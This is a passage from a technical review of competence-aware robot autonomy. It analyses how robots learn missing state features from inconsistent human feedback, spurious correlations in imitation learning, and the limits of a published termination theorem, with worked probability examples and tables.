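SkillWrapper resembles refinement most closely. Its clean and dirty plates are like refinement's push and pull doors, but SkillWrapper relies on whether the robot succeeded, while refinement relies on how the person responded.

SkillWrapper needs only one successful attempt and one failed attempt to start searching for a predicate, because it assumes that a skill always has the same result in the same situation. But real skills sometimes fail at random. A gripper that slips 5% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts, and each failure could start a search for a feature that doesn't exist. Scoring each candidate on all the data gives some protection, although the weakness in the threshold reduces it. Refinement requires a stronger pattern, so it should raise fewer false alarms.

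The more recent *EMPIRIC* (2026) allows for explanations other than a missing feature when a result is unexpected. Its agent attaches expected results to each step of its plan and checks them afterward. If it expects two glued blocks to rise together and they separate, it can change its plan, gather more information, adjust its estimates or rewrite its model of the world.

Learning from outcomes also requires the robot to fail. SkillWrapper prompts for sequences that sometimes violate a skill's preconditions, which is acceptable for stacking bowls but not for crossing a street. In a competence-aware system, the person can refuse an action before the robot tries it, and the system can learn from the refusal during refinement.

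SkillWrapper's greatest limitation for this problem is that it can't find features that matter only to the person, because they don't affect whether an action succeeds. An autonomous car that waits behind a parked truck succeeds in waiting whether or not another car is stuck behind it. However often the driver took the wheel out of embarrassment, SkillWrapper would find no failed attempt to compare with the successful ones. More data of the same kind or a better vision-language model wouldn't help.

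A designer could use refinement's test to identify the unpredictable state, then have the vision-language model compare a photograph from an approved attempt with one from a refused attempt, instead of comparing a success with a failure. This might combine the strengths of both methods, but none of the three papers tested it. It would also work only if the photographs showed what the person was reacting to; a forward-facing camera, for example, would miss a car behind the robot.

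Learning from outcomes has one advantage over learning from feedback. SkillWrapper relearns what its skills do after each round, so it could also correct errors in the transition model that refinement does not, such as failing to predict a slip on a wet floor.

### Misread photographs

A good predicate is of little use if the model misjudges when it is true. Yang and colleagues checked GPT-5's answers by hand and found that 86.7% were correct for the Franka arm and 98.5% for the two Kuka arms. All the errors on the Franka arm involved two predicates, "gripper is empty" and "holding", which GPT-5 judged correctly only 60% of the time. It had trouble seeing a sponge in the gripper, possibly because the sponge was close in color to the background. These two predicates caused all of the arm's planning failures.

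A planner is sensitive to such errors because it needs the whole description to be right. The Franka arm's model makes 11 true-or-false judgments about each scene. If each were 98% reliable and the errors were independent, the whole description would be correct only 80% of the time.

Changes in the scene also affected accuracy:

- From a more distant camera position, accuracy for the Franka arm's two gripper predicates was 80%, compared with 100% from closer up.
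- In heavy shadow, accuracy for whether a knife was in a container fell to 73%.
- With unfamiliar objects, GPT-5 sometimes took a small plate for a saucer, and accuracy for whether something was stacked on the plate fell to 73%.

Athalye and colleagues likewise traced every failure on Spot, and most of those in simulation, to misread images. The rules pix2pred had learned were adequate in those cases. The models used in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

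For a competence-aware system, such errors could hide a correct discovery. Suppose that half the doors are push doors, that the person gives the right answer 95% of the time, and that the model identifies the type of door correctly 90% of the time. Among the doors it labels "push", the approval rate is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

If the robot required more than 90% confidence, it would still treat these doors as unpredictable and might keep looking for another feature. If the person let it open "push" doors unsupervised, it would also try to push one pull door in ten.

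One remedy is to train a separate classifier for each predicate. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system that takes proposals from a language model, refines them using the robot's data, and trains classifiers on visual features from a few real demonstrations.

### Redundant predicates and a borrowed vocabulary

SkillWrapper doesn't filter out synonymous or opposite predicates. For the Kuka robot, it kept both "lid off" and "closed", as well as separate predicates for holding the jar in the left gripper and holding it in either gripper. These redundant predicates give the model more to label and more chances to make a mistake.

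An extra predicate can also make the rules worse. In the burger simulation, SkillWrapper invented a predicate for whether an item was on the cutting board, which split the records into very small groups. With only a few successes in a group, coincidences can look like preconditions. Yang and colleagues give this as a main reason SkillWrapper's rules did worse than the expert's. Refinement has a similar problem when it adds a feature to the whole model.

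The range of predicates also depends on the pretrained model. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Qwen3-VL, an open model, on four pairs of attempts. The two models labeled photographs about equally well, but GPT-5 proposed the right predicate much more reliably. Two robots with the same cameras and experience could therefore end up with different features if their designers chose different models.

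*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* acknowledges that human prior knowledge limits the predicates its system can discover, because the system learns from human demonstrations and from models trained on human data. This limit is often helpful, because a supervisor can understand and check a feature that has an ordinary name. But a robot may also fail for reasons that have no common name, such as a particular combination of wheel wear and floor texture.

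*Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) relies more on the robot's own experience. After a failure, its system, ReSYNC, learns a new skill to recover from it. The system then looks for predicates that change when the robot fails, recovers or continues to the next step, and trains a classifier to detect them without human-labeled examples. It keeps the predicates most useful for planning. This could uncover a condition that a language model would not have proposed, but the robot still has to fail before it can learn.

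## Whether inconsistent feedback shows that a feature is missing

SkillWrapper looks for a new predicate when two attempts at the same skill have different results. Refinement starts from differences in a person's answers, which can have many more causes. In 2020, Basich and colleagues reasoned that people give the same feedback in the same situation, apart from a little noise. So if the feedback for one of the robot's states looks random, that state probably covers situations that the person tells apart.

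A mixed record shows only that the person is less consistent than the designer supposes, that the robot's features don't cover everything the person responds to, or both. Refinement always proceeds as if features are missing.

The definition of "consistent" also changed between papers. Under the 2020 definition, a person was consistent if they gave the same signal whenever the robot took the same action in the same state. The supervisor who approves push doors and refuses pull doors is inconsistent by that definition, because the robot records both as "closed door". In 2022, Basich and colleagues defined consistency by the features the person uses, which makes the same supervisor consistent.

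But the newer definition puts no limit on what a person's features can be. If a supervisor refuses more often when tired, we could call tiredness a feature, and almost any mixed record would then show that a feature is missing. It is more useful to ask whether the robot could sense something that would keep predicting the person's answers.

### Ordinary mistakes

Even if the robot's description of a doorway is complete, the person will sometimes answer wrongly. Suppose they are right 95% of the time and δ = 0.10, so the robot suspects a state when the most common answer makes up 90% of the record or less. After 30 visits, three mistakes are enough:

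Pr(3 or more mistakes in 30) = 1 − (0.215 + 0.339 + 0.259) ≈ 0.19.

On a map with 100 such states, the robot would wrongly flag about 19 as suspect. The algorithm therefore adds a probability test. With the 1% threshold from the earlier example, a state remains suspect only if it has at least six mistakes in 30 visits, which happens 0.3% of the time.

This protection depends on knowing how often the person is wrong. The table shows how many complete states the robot would suspect if the designer assumes 95% accuracy and the person is actually less reliable:

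| Visits per state | Person's true accuracy | Suspect by raw counts | Suspect after the probability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 19% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 85% | 85% | 29% |
| 100 | 95% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 85% | 94% | 90% |

If the robot wrongly assumes that the person is right 95% of the time, more feedback makes it suspect more complete states of missing a feature. After 100 visits, it suspects nine in ten of them, because their records don't fit that assumption.

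A false suspicion doesn't always lead the robot to add a false feature. The robot still has to find an inactive feature that improves its predictions on held-back records, and purely random mistakes rarely make a feature pass that test, so the robot usually just wastes a search. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more likely to produce a false feature. If a supervisor gets careless late in the day, for example, time of day becomes a good predictor of their answers.

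People may also have to respond when they don't know the right answer. Basich and colleagues explain that in the 2022 obstacle test, the simulated passenger called Cautious takes over in bad weather because they feel less sure of what the car can detect. The weather doesn't affect the simulated car, but the passenger can express doubt only by overriding the car.

A designer could add a signal that lets the supervisor say "I am not sure". Without it, a supervisor who has to guess about a door gives a mix of approvals and refusals, which may cause the robot to search for a missing feature. If the supervisor can say "not sure" every time, the feedback is consistent, and the robot can plan to hand over that door. The signal would not help with people who are confidently wrong.

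### A person who is still getting to know the robot

A new supervisor might refuse to let the robot open heavy doors, see it manage a few under supervision, and then approve every later attempt. Basich and colleagues accept that feedback is likely to change as people see how the system performs. They expect it to settle as long as the robot's abilities stay the same, so early mistakes should not matter in the long run.

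The training and standard feedback criteria they recommend could speed this up, but the criteria could also remove information that refinement needs. If a company tells its drivers to override only when the car is unsafe, the driver stuck behind the parked truck may put up with the wait, and the car will never learn that waiting bothers them.

The argument that early mistakes stop mattering applies better to the basic system than to refinement. Suppose a supervisor refuses the first ten attempts at a door and approves all the later ones. The basic system's estimate of approval climbs toward 100%. But even with the probability test, the state remains suspect until about the 90th attempt, so the robot may search until then for a feature that separates the refusals from the approvals.

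If the robot started work in a snowy January, the weather might separate refusals from approvals almost perfectly. Holding back randomly chosen records for validation would not prevent this mistake, because the training and validation sets would both contain some of the early refusals. The robot would then keep the weather in its planner for good, since refinement never removes a feature.

The order of the answers could help show whether the supervisor changed their mind or the robot is missing a feature. If the supervisor changed their mind, the refusals come first and the approvals later. If the robot is failing to distinguish push doors from pull doors, the refusals and approvals are mixed, depending on the order in which it meets the doors. The algorithm's probability test ignores the order of answers, so a designer would have to add this check. The check could still fail because a missing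 feature that changes slowly, such as the season, also produces long runs of the same answer.

In the navigation test by Basich and colleagues, one simulated person's consistency rose from 0.6 to 1.0 over the first five trips. The car learned about as quickly with this person as with people whose consistency stayed at 0.9 or 1.0. However, the test used the basic system without refinement, so the person's early errors could not lead the car to add a wrong feature.

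The simulated change was also brief and mild. The person was fully consistent for 96 of the 100 trips. Even on the first trip, a consistency of 0.6 meant being right about 80% of the time with two possible answers, since about half of the random picks would be correct. A real newcomer's mistakes would probably lean in one direction, toward too much caution or too much trust.

### Several people with different standards

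If two supervisors share a robot, one may approve every attempt at a heavy door while the other refuses every attempt. Each is consistent, but if they work equally often, the robot's combined record shows 50% approval.

The overrides from the two safety drivers in the prototype autonomous car give some idea of how much real people differ. An override meant that the driver braked or accelerated while the car was driving under supervision. Basich and colleagues don't say what the three types of override or the eleven features were. These are the correlations for three of the features:

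| Feature | First driver: types 1, 2, 3 | Second driver: types 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.171, −0.146, −0.055 | 0.222, 0.255, −0.410 |
| 5 | −0.379, 0.257, 0.205 | −0.372, 0.311, 0.208 |
| 11 | 0.175, −0.059, −0.168 | 0.325, 0.295, −0.549 |

The correlations for feature 5 are almost the same for both drivers. Feature 1 correlates negatively with the second type of override for one driver and positively for the other. Two of the second driver's coefficients, −0.410 and −0.549, are outside the ±0.4 range that Basich and colleagues report.

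The first of their two conclusions from the data is that no single model of feedback fits everyone. The table supports this, but the drivers may also have met different traffic. The paper doesn't give the number of overrides, and with 100 records per driver, a correlation of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

Their second conclusion is that even experts have trouble listing in advance every feature that people respond to. This may well be true, but weak correlations don't show it, because a driver may respond to several features together. Imagine a driver who brakes exactly when there is a pedestrian, a blocked view and another vehicle, all at once. If each is present half the time, independently of the others, the driver brakes one time in eight. The correlation between any one of these features and braking is then

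(0.125 − 0.5 × 0.125) / (0.5 × 0.331) ≈ 0.38.

That is below 0.4, even though no feature is missing from a model that contains all three. A decision tree could predict this driver perfectly.

The table also has a pattern that makes it harder to interpret. If we multiply the first driver's three correlations by 1, 0.90 and 0.72, they add up to almost exactly zero for each of the eleven features. Weights of 1, 0.59 and 0.91 do the same for the second driver. We would expect this if every record contained exactly one of the three types. The data would then either leave out the moments when the driver did nothing or count doing nothing as one of the types. If they leave those moments out, the correlations show how the types of override differ but can't help predict when a driver will intervene.

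A better test would train a feedback profile on all eleven features together, using moments both with and without an override, and measure how well it predicted new overrides. If it predicted them poorly, the cause could still be either a missing feature or an inconsistent driver.

The simplest way to handle differences between people is to keep a separate feedback profile for each person. The robot would have to know who was responding, and it would have fewer records to learn from for each profile. The designer would also have to decide whether a feature that matters to one person should go into the planner for everyone.

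In 2023, Mahmud and colleagues presented a more general solution, the contextual competence-aware system, which lets the best level of autonomy depend on the operator and their current condition as well as on the robot's situation. Basich's dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, reports that the basic system's theoretical guarantees also hold for this model, which can represent everything the basic one can and more.

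The contextual model can represent a tired supervisor without treating tiredness as a property of the door, but its guarantees don't establish that a robot could find the right explanation for a mixed record. A system that combined this model with refinement would have to decide, for each mixed record, whether to add a detail about the situation or about the operator.

### Feedback about what the robot is about to do

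Refinement assumes that each signal is about the robot's current state and action. But a passenger who expects trouble at a crossing may take the wheel half a block before reaching the crossing.

Suppose a car makes 100 trips along a street that leads to a school crossing. On 50 of them, the passenger sees children ahead and takes over before the car reaches the crossing. On the other 50, the car drives over the crossing and the passenger doesn't object. The car's record for the street shows 50% overrides, although the passenger has no complaint about how it drives on the street. Its record for the crossing shows no overrides, because the car is in control there only on the trips that didn't worry the passenger.

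The early overrides therefore distort two records. On the street, the car searches for a missing feature, and at the crossing it may ask for more autonomy than the passenger would want.

In 2022, Basich and colleagues left the problem of feedback that comes too early or too late to future work. In 2023, Basich and colleagues addressed early feedback, which they call proactive feedback. In the school example, the car could then treat the override as a response to the crossing, but refinement would have to reassign such signals before searching for mixed records.

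### Causes that no sensor records

Sometimes a feature is missing, but the robot cannot sense it. Basich and colleagues give black ice and a nearby obstacle in dense fog as examples. A person who knows about the obstacle would refuse to let the robot continue, but the robot would record the same fog as on days when the way was clear.

The proof that a robot eventually runs out of indiscriminate states doesn't apply here, so a state may stay suspect indefinitely, and the robot may search again each time it gets more feedback. Each search gives irrelevant features another chance to pass validation. If that chance were 2% per search and the searches were independent, the robot would have a 64% chance of accepting at least one irrelevant feature in 50 searches. The real figure would be lower, because successive searches share most of their data. Still, a robot that has searched several times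 without success should probably stop and ask someone.

### Missing features that the robot never suspects

A feature can also be missing when the feedback looks consistent. In the navigation test, the Cautious passenger takes over whenever it snows at night. If snowy nights account for 4% of the car's visits to a certain road, and the passenger never intervenes there otherwise, the responses agree 96% of the time. With δ = 0.10, the robot looks for a missing feature only if agreement is 90% or lower, so it never examines this state while that rate holds, however many visits it makes.

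Lowering δ doesn't solve the problem, because δ can't go below 0.05 for a person who is right 95% of the time, so the robot can never require more than 95% agreement.

This kind of error can be more dangerous than a false alarm. An override rate of 4% is well below the 15% limit for unsupervised driving in the navigation test, and also below the 5% limit that Basich and colleagues used in the obstacle test. The car could therefore be allowed to drive unsupervised on this road at all times, including the snowy nights when the passenger always wants to take over. In the navigation test, a car that drives unsupervised receives no overrides, so it would not discover its mistake.

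Whether the car finds the feature may depend on when it starts work. If five of its first ten visits happen on snowy nights, it records five overrides and immediately has reason to search. If it starts in summer, it may already have permission to drive alone by the time it snows.

The pattern would be much easier to see across the whole map. If the car visited 200 roads 50 times each, with the same share of snowy nights, it would have 10,000 records and 400 overrides, all of them in snow at night. Refinement misses this pattern because it decides whether to search by checking one state at a time. A designer could have the robot regularly search all its records together for useful features, but this would also give irrelevant features more chances to pass.

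### Showing a person the same scene again

The most direct way to separate these explanations would be to show the same person identical scenes repeatedly. An experimenter could film 10 push doors and 10 pull doors, all of which the robot records as "closed door". The person would watch each film five times, in shuffled order over several days, and say each time whether the robot should go ahead.

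If the person answers at random, two answers to the same film will agree about 50% of the time. If the person is responding to the type of door and is right 95% of the time, two answers to the same film will agree about 90% of the time:

0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.905.

Answers to different films would still agree only about half the time. The gap between the two rates would show that the person was responding to something in the films that the robot's state leaves out. If the answers agreed within each day but changed during the experiment, the person had probably changed their mind. Repeating the experiment with other people would show how much their standards differed.

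The published tests of refinement could not settle this question, because apart from the TurtleBot3 trial they used simulated people whose consistency the researchers had chosen. In an experiment with films, people might remember their earlier answers, and someone watching a film of a parked truck would not feel pressure from the car behind. For driving, a simulator that repeats the same traffic would be more realistic.

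A delivery robot could do a rougher version of this test with the answers it already has, if it knows which door each answer was about. If the answers agree at each door but differ between doors, the cause is probably something permanent about the doors, such as how they open. If the answers are mixed at every door, the cause must be something that changes, either around the door or in the person.

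## Whether the feature found is the right one

Even if a feature is missing, the person is consistent, and the robot can sense the feature, the robot still has to pick it out from everything else it senses. Basich and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, refinement eventually removes every unpredictable state, but their proof assumes that the search finds useful features and that validation accepts them. The robot can also remove those states using features that merely correlate with the person's real reasons.

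### The termination theorem

Let F be all the features the robot can sense, Fᴴ the features the person uses, and Iₜ the number of indiscriminate states at time t. In the 2021 version, Basich and colleagues assume that:

- the robot can sense everything the person uses (Fᴴ ⊆ F);
- the person gives the correct signal with probability at least ε;
- the discrimination slack is positive;
- the robot keeps trying every action in every state, and its feedback profile converges.

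Then there is a time t\* such that

Iₜ = 0 for all t > t\*.

The proof has two cases. In the first, the planner at some point uses all of the person's features. Each state then covers only situations that the person treats alike. The recorded share of correct signals approaches its true value, which is at least ε and therefore above the required confidence of 1 − δ, so every state eventually passes.

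In the second case, the planner always lacks at least one of the person's features. If a state is still indiscriminate after a lot of feedback, some set of the missing features must be a discriminator for it, and the robot adds a discriminator. Because the list of features is finite, the robot eventually either runs out of indiscriminate states or adds all the person's features, and then the first case applies.

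Two details need correcting. The definition of an indiscriminate state requires "positive slack" to mean δ > 1 − ε, but the 2022 version by Basich and colleagues requires only δ > 0. Both versions also argue that because large errors become less and less likely, their probability must be exactly zero from some time on. That doesn't follow, but the strong law of large numbers gives nearly the same result, that with probability 1 every estimate is close enough to the truth from some time on.

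That time may be very late, because the estimate has to come within δ − (1 − ε) of the true value. With ε = 0.95 and δ = 0.10, this margin is 0.05, and the robot needs 171 answers for each state and action before the margin equals three standard errors. With δ = 0.06, the margin is 0.01 and the robot needs 4,275 answers.

A robot that plans well also tends to stop visiting some situations, which violates the condition that it keep visiting all of them. The TurtleBot3 ended up on a route with no pull doors, and a car in the navigation test gets no feedback while it drives unsupervised.

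The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a small set of features. A robot that used its entire list from the first day would already be in the first case, so the conclusion would follow without any refinement.

Finally, Iₜ can be zero while an important feature is missing, as happened on the road where the passenger took over only on rare snowy nights.

### Features that matter only together

The proof sketch Basich and colleagues gave in 2020 relies on a stronger claim. They argue that, with enough data, the features the person uses will have a correlation near 1 with the feedback, and at least as high as that of any irrelevant feature. The supervisor who stops the robot when its headlight is on by day or off at night is a counterexample. This person approves when exactly one of the statements "the headlight is on" and "it is day" is true.

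If the fraction of daytime records is q whether the headlight is on or off, the approval rate is 1 − q with the headlight on and q with it off, a difference of 1 − 2q. At q = 0.5 the difference is zero, so the headlight and approval are uncorrelated.

The problem is less severe when the balance is uneven. If q is 0.3 and the headlight is on half the time, the headlight has a correlation of 0.4 with approval. Door color had the same correlation in the earlier example, so the 2022 validation rule would again accept the feature and the 2021 rule would reject it. The more permissive 2022 rule is better here because it would let the robot find the pair one feature at a time. Once the robot had added the headlight, the time of day would predict every answer within each of the two new states.

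The later versions of the proof avoid the false claim by allowing the discriminator to be a set of any size. The guarantee then covers only a robot that will test sets as large as the person's reasons require. With 20 inactive features, there are 1,350 sets of up to three features and over a million sets in all, and each set tested needs its own feedback profile.

Testing more candidates takes more computing time and also makes it more likely that a useless one will pass validation by coincidence. If each useless candidate had a 0.1% chance of passing, independently of the others, at least one would pass in about 2% of searches over the 20 single features, and in 74% of searches that also included pairs and triples.

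Larger sets can also include features that don't improve prediction. The pair "door type and color" predicts approval just as well as door type alone, so a robot that tested pairs first might add both. This is a good reason to start with small sets and enlarge them only when the search fails, as Basich and colleagues suggest.

### Splits that create unpredictable states

As mentioned earlier, the remark that a discriminator never makes a good state indiscriminate is true only because the old state ceases to exist. Take a robot that has asked 100 times to cross a courtyard and received 96 approvals. The state is predictable with δ = 0.10. Because of a problem elsewhere on the map, the robot then adds the weather to its planner:

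| State | Approvals | Share | Indiscriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard | 96 of 100 | 96% | No |
| Courtyard, no snow | 92 of 92 | 100% | No |
| Courtyard, snow | 4 of 8 | 50% | Yes |

The number of indiscriminate states can therefore rise as the robot adds features. The theorem still holds, because the robot can add only as many features as its list contains.

The rise is useful here because it lets the robot notice the four refusals among eight answers, when they were too rare to notice among 100. If all four came at night, the robot can now discover that as well. In this way, refinement can find rare patterns that it misses when it checks one large state at a time.

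Under the definition Basich and colleagues gave in 2020, a discriminator must not turn any good state into an indiscriminate one. A robot enforcing this condition would have rejected weather as a discriminator because of the courtyard, where weather matters. Dropping the condition was probably right, even though the remark that replaced it is misleading.

Small states raise the risk of false alarms, but the probability test can distinguish this record from an ordinary mistake. If approval is correct, the probability of seven approvals and one refusal is 28%, while that of four of each is 0.04%.

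### Features that matter in only a few places

The theorem's statement omits α, the margin by which a discriminator must improve the feedback profile, but its proof holds only if the missing features improve the profile by that margin.

Suppose α is 5 percentage points of accuracy, and a feature raises accuracy from 50% to 95% in a single state. If that state supplies a share w of the records, overall accuracy improves by 0.45w, so the feature passes only if w is at least about 11%. Below that, more feedback doesn't help, because the share stays the same however many records the robot collects. The state would remain indiscriminate forever, contrary to the theorem, even though the robot could sense the right feature and the person never changed.

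The 2021 experiments made this less likely by keeping separate records for each action. A feature of doors then had to improve predictions only about actions the robot takes at doors. But a feature that mattered at one door out of 50 could still fail.

A designer could measure the improvement in the suspect state alone, where it would be 45 points, but this leaves little data. If the robot has 40 answers from that state and holds back a quarter for validation, it has only 10 to test on. A predictor that guesses at random gets at least eight of 10 right about 5% of the time, so among 20 irrelevant features, at least one would do this well about two times in three if their guesses were independent. The same robot could use a smaller margin once it had a few hundred answers from the state, so it may be better to tie α to the amount of data than to fix it in advance.

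### How hard it is to find the smallest set

Talvitie and colleagues worked out how much a learner may have to check to find the coarsest description of its surroundings that still makes the predictions it needs. The amount depends on the system's linear dimension, n, which is roughly the number of separate quantities needed to predict everything the system might do. For the three-by-three grid described earlier, n is 9.

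A description is too coarse if it treats two histories as the same although they lead to different predictions. Talvitie and colleagues proved that the learner can find every such conflict by checking predictions up to n steps ahead, after histories shorter than n² steps. It can then build the smallest accurate description from the results. For the small grid, this means checking predictions up to nine steps ahead, after histories of up to 80 steps. With four possible moves at each step, there are about 10⁴⁸ sequences of 80 moves.

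They also constructed systems in which the shortest pair of histories that exposes a conflict has (n² − 1)/2 + 1 steps, which is 41 when n is 9. A search limited to short histories therefore can't always expose a conflict, however it is designed.

Most systems should be easier than that. On a five-by-five grid, Talvitie and colleagues found the right description with histories of one step and predictions of three. They also tried a method that makes each justified split as soon as it finds one, then searches again. On the grid, this method needed predictions of only one step, and in a simulation of a machine with five parts it needed about a tenth as much data. However, it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest description, and with a lenient statistical test, an early false split led to more false splits.

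Refinement works in this second way, so it has similar strengths and weaknesses. Its basic task is easier because it predicts only the person's next signal. But it faces the harder problem if the planner has to predict how an added feature will change, such as whether a car will be waiting behind at the next intersection.

The machine also shows a limit of any method that adds whole features. Each of its five parts can be in one of four conditions, which gives a linear dimension of 1,024. A model with a dimension of 22 is enough to predict whether the machine will make a good product, because it needs to record only whether any part is broken and, if not, how many parts are in each condition. Refinement could add the condition of all five parts, but it could use the counts instead only if a designer had already put them on the list.

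### Stand-ins for the person's real reasons

A feature can make feedback predictable without being what the person responds to. In the campus tests, the robot avoided the decoy features, but door color matched door size perfectly in only one building. If the robot had worked only there, no amount of feedback could have shown whether the person was responding to color or size. Color would have removed the indiscriminate states just as well as size, and the search would have stopped.

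An irrelevant feature can even outrank the relevant ones. A supervisor might refuse to let the robot cross a courtyard exactly when it is both rainy and dark. If rain and darkness each occur half the time, independently of each other, each has a correlation of 0.58 with refusal. People tend to stay indoors on wet nights, so the courtyard might be empty on 90% of them and on only 10% of other occasions. Its emptiness would then have a correlation of 0.76 with refusal, and the robot would choose that feature first.

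The robot can partly correct that mistake. When the courtyard is empty, the person still approves a quarter of the time, so the state remains indiscriminate. The robot therefore keeps searching and adds features for rain and darkness, which leaves it with three features when two would be enough.

A more accurate stand-in does more damage, because it ends the search. With a person who is right 95% of the time and δ = 0.10, a stand-in that matches the real feature in a fraction r of cases gives a predictable state if

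0.95r + 0.05(1 − r) > 0.90,

which means that r must be above 94.4%. Past that point the robot has no reason to look further, even if the real feature is on its list.

Sometimes the robot can only use a stand-in for the feature that matters. In 2021 work by Basich and colleagues, the robot could not sense pedestrians and used the time of day instead. The researchers counted the time of day among the missing "causal" features, but their simulated person responded to the pedestrians. The difference hardly matters on an ordinary weekday. During a holiday, though, the robot would ask for unnecessary help at an empty crosswalk at noon. On the evening of a concert, it might cross unsupervised through a crowd. That error is more serious, and it produces no feedback to correct it.

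In 2020, Basich and colleagues wrote that it may be worth adding correlated features when the real ones are unavailable, but warned that these can cause problems where the correlation doesn't hold. They considered solving this key to making the method more robust. Their later experiments did not include a place or time where a correlated feature stopped working.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a simulation in which a four-legged robot learns to cross a windy maze from demonstrations. The robot cannot sense which way its body is facing, and the compass it has as a substitute is disturbed by the wind. With methods that use the compass, the robot learns to steer by it and turns into walls when the wind changes direction. Methods that account for cause and effect exclude the compass, so the robot learns to navigate by position, joint angles and velocities. The equivalent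 for a competence-aware system would be to keep treating the crosswalk as unpredictable and asking for help, which takes more effort from the person but is safer than relying on the clock.

### Why held-back records do not reveal the problem

Researchers in imitation learning, where a robot copies an expert's actions, have studied this kind of error for years. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns to brake from video of a human driver. If the video includes the dashboard, the car can learn to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on. The light predicts the driver's braking very well, but it is an effect of braking, so the car fails on the road. If the dashboard is covered, the car learns to watch for pedestrians.

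Wang and colleagues trained driving programs in a realistic video game with and without a record of the car's recent positions. The program with the record made better predictions on demonstrations held back from training, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions as the program without the record.

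Refinement's validation step has the same limitation. The held-back answers come from the same buildings and weeks as the training answers, so they contain the same coincidences. Passing validation shows only that a feature predicts the person's answers under those conditions.

A problem like the brake light could also occur in a competence-aware system. In the prototype autonomous car, an override meant that the driver braked or accelerated. If the car logged its deceleration a moment too late, that reading would predict overrides almost perfectly and pass any validation rule. It would be useless for planning, because the car would have it only after the driver had stepped in. Designers can prevent this by recording every candidate feature before the person responds.

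### Recent attempts to separate causes from coincidences

In several recent studies, researchers deliberately trained robots with a misleading cue and then changed the conditions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, taught two simulated arms to pass a red cube from one to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay nearby. *CUPID* (2025) describes a real arm that had to pull a book from a shelf in one direction if another book lay on top of it, and in a different direction otherwise. In the training data, a white background tended to appear with one of the directions.

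Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, studied choices between two recorded attempts, which are closer to the feedback in a competence-aware system. In one task, the preferred attempt always involved the larger cube, which was always red. The table shows success rates for the two robots and, for the choices, how often the model agreed with the correct preference:

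| Task | Change in the test | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | Irrelevant cubes removed | 23% | 82% |
| Pulling out a book | Different arrangements, always with a white background | 44% | 84% |
| Judging who picked up the larger cube | Colors swapped | 60% | 82% |
| Judging pushes from images | Background colors swapped | 37% | 79% |

The arms that passed the cube had succeeded 89% of the time while the cubes irrelevant to the task were present, but removing those cubes ruined their performance.

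Chen and colleagues adapted a remedy from de Haan and colleagues. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs by switching inputs off at random, then let the robot try different subsets and keep one that performed well. Because n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets and their encoded image has 153,600 values, the search can only sample. Sampling still did much better than using a random subset, which succeeded 48% of the time. Training with varied numbers of irrelevant cubes did even better, at 91%, but only when the mixture included many scenes with few cubes. When every training scene had six, the success rate was 34%.

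The bookshelf experiment shows how a classifier can pick out the wrong feature. *CUPID* traces failures to the demonstrations responsible for them and rebalances the training data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which covers the same experiment, compares this with a method that trains classifiers to tell failed attempts from successful ones. That method attributed the failures to the book on top, when the white background was causing them. The background was white in every test, so its color could not distinguish failures from successes. Refinement also looks for features that distinguish one kind of outcome from another, so it would make the same mistake.

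Hwang and colleagues add a short reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". Their model represents an attempt as a list of numbers, x, and the reason as another list, r. It separates the part of x that lies in the direction of r,

x∥ = (x · r / ‖r‖²) r,

from the rest. Training then requires x∥ to explain the choice and penalizes differences in the rest, where the color should end up. Without reasons, collecting more choices barely helped, because every new choice contained the same coincidence. With reasons attached to only a quarter of the choices, accuracy with swapped colors was still 78%. The benefit was not universal, and in one of four tasks the model with reasons did slightly worse than the one without. A program generated all the choices and reasons, so the study doesn't show how well this works with people who give vague or mistaken reasons.

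Irrelevant cues still mislead robots that learn directly from camera images. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists camera angle, background and lighting among them. Practice may help in some cases. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a real two-armed robot packed the wrong grocery item in 3 of 20 trials before further training on the job and in none of 20 afterward. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. If the error rate had not changed, all three errors would still have fallen in the first 20 trials about 12% of the time.

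### Choosing which doors to ask about

De Haan and colleagues also propose asking the expert about situations where candidate explanations disagree most. This would suit a competence-aware system. Suppose the robot cannot tell whether a supervisor refuses heavy doors or red ones. It should ask about a lightweight red door. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, one approval favors weight over color as the explanation by 19 to 1, and a second raises this to 361 to 1. Under the driving simulation's scoring, each question carries a penalty of 2, plus another 3 if the answer is no.

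The robot would need to keep several candidate features instead of choosing the best one, and find a door for which they predict different outcomes. If every heavy door in the building is red, it has to wait until it works elsewhere, ask the supervisor for a reason, or use an edited scene like those in Ngui and colleagues' work.

The same questions could help the robot discard a stand-in, which refinement currently cannot do. Once it has added door size, it could retrain the feedback profile without color and remove color if the predictions are just as good.

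## Cameras, large state spaces and the case for not naming features

In the simulations, refinement chose from at most six inactive features, and each already had a name and a clear set of values. A delivery robot's camera supplies far more information, but nobody has sorted it into features. Scale causes three separate problems: the planner has more states to handle, the robot has fewer answers about each state, and the search has more candidates to test.

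### Three costs of adding features

In the 2022 navigation test by Basich and colleagues, the state at an intersection includes whether pedestrians are present, whether the view is blocked, the number of other vehicles (zero to four) and the heading. Assuming four headings, each intersection has 2 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 80 states.

Adding all six inactive features multiplies this number by 2⁴ × 2 × 3 = 96, while adding only the two that matter to the passenger called Cautious, the weather and the time of day, multiplies it by 2 × 3 = 6. Suppose the car has 480 answers about one action at one intersection:

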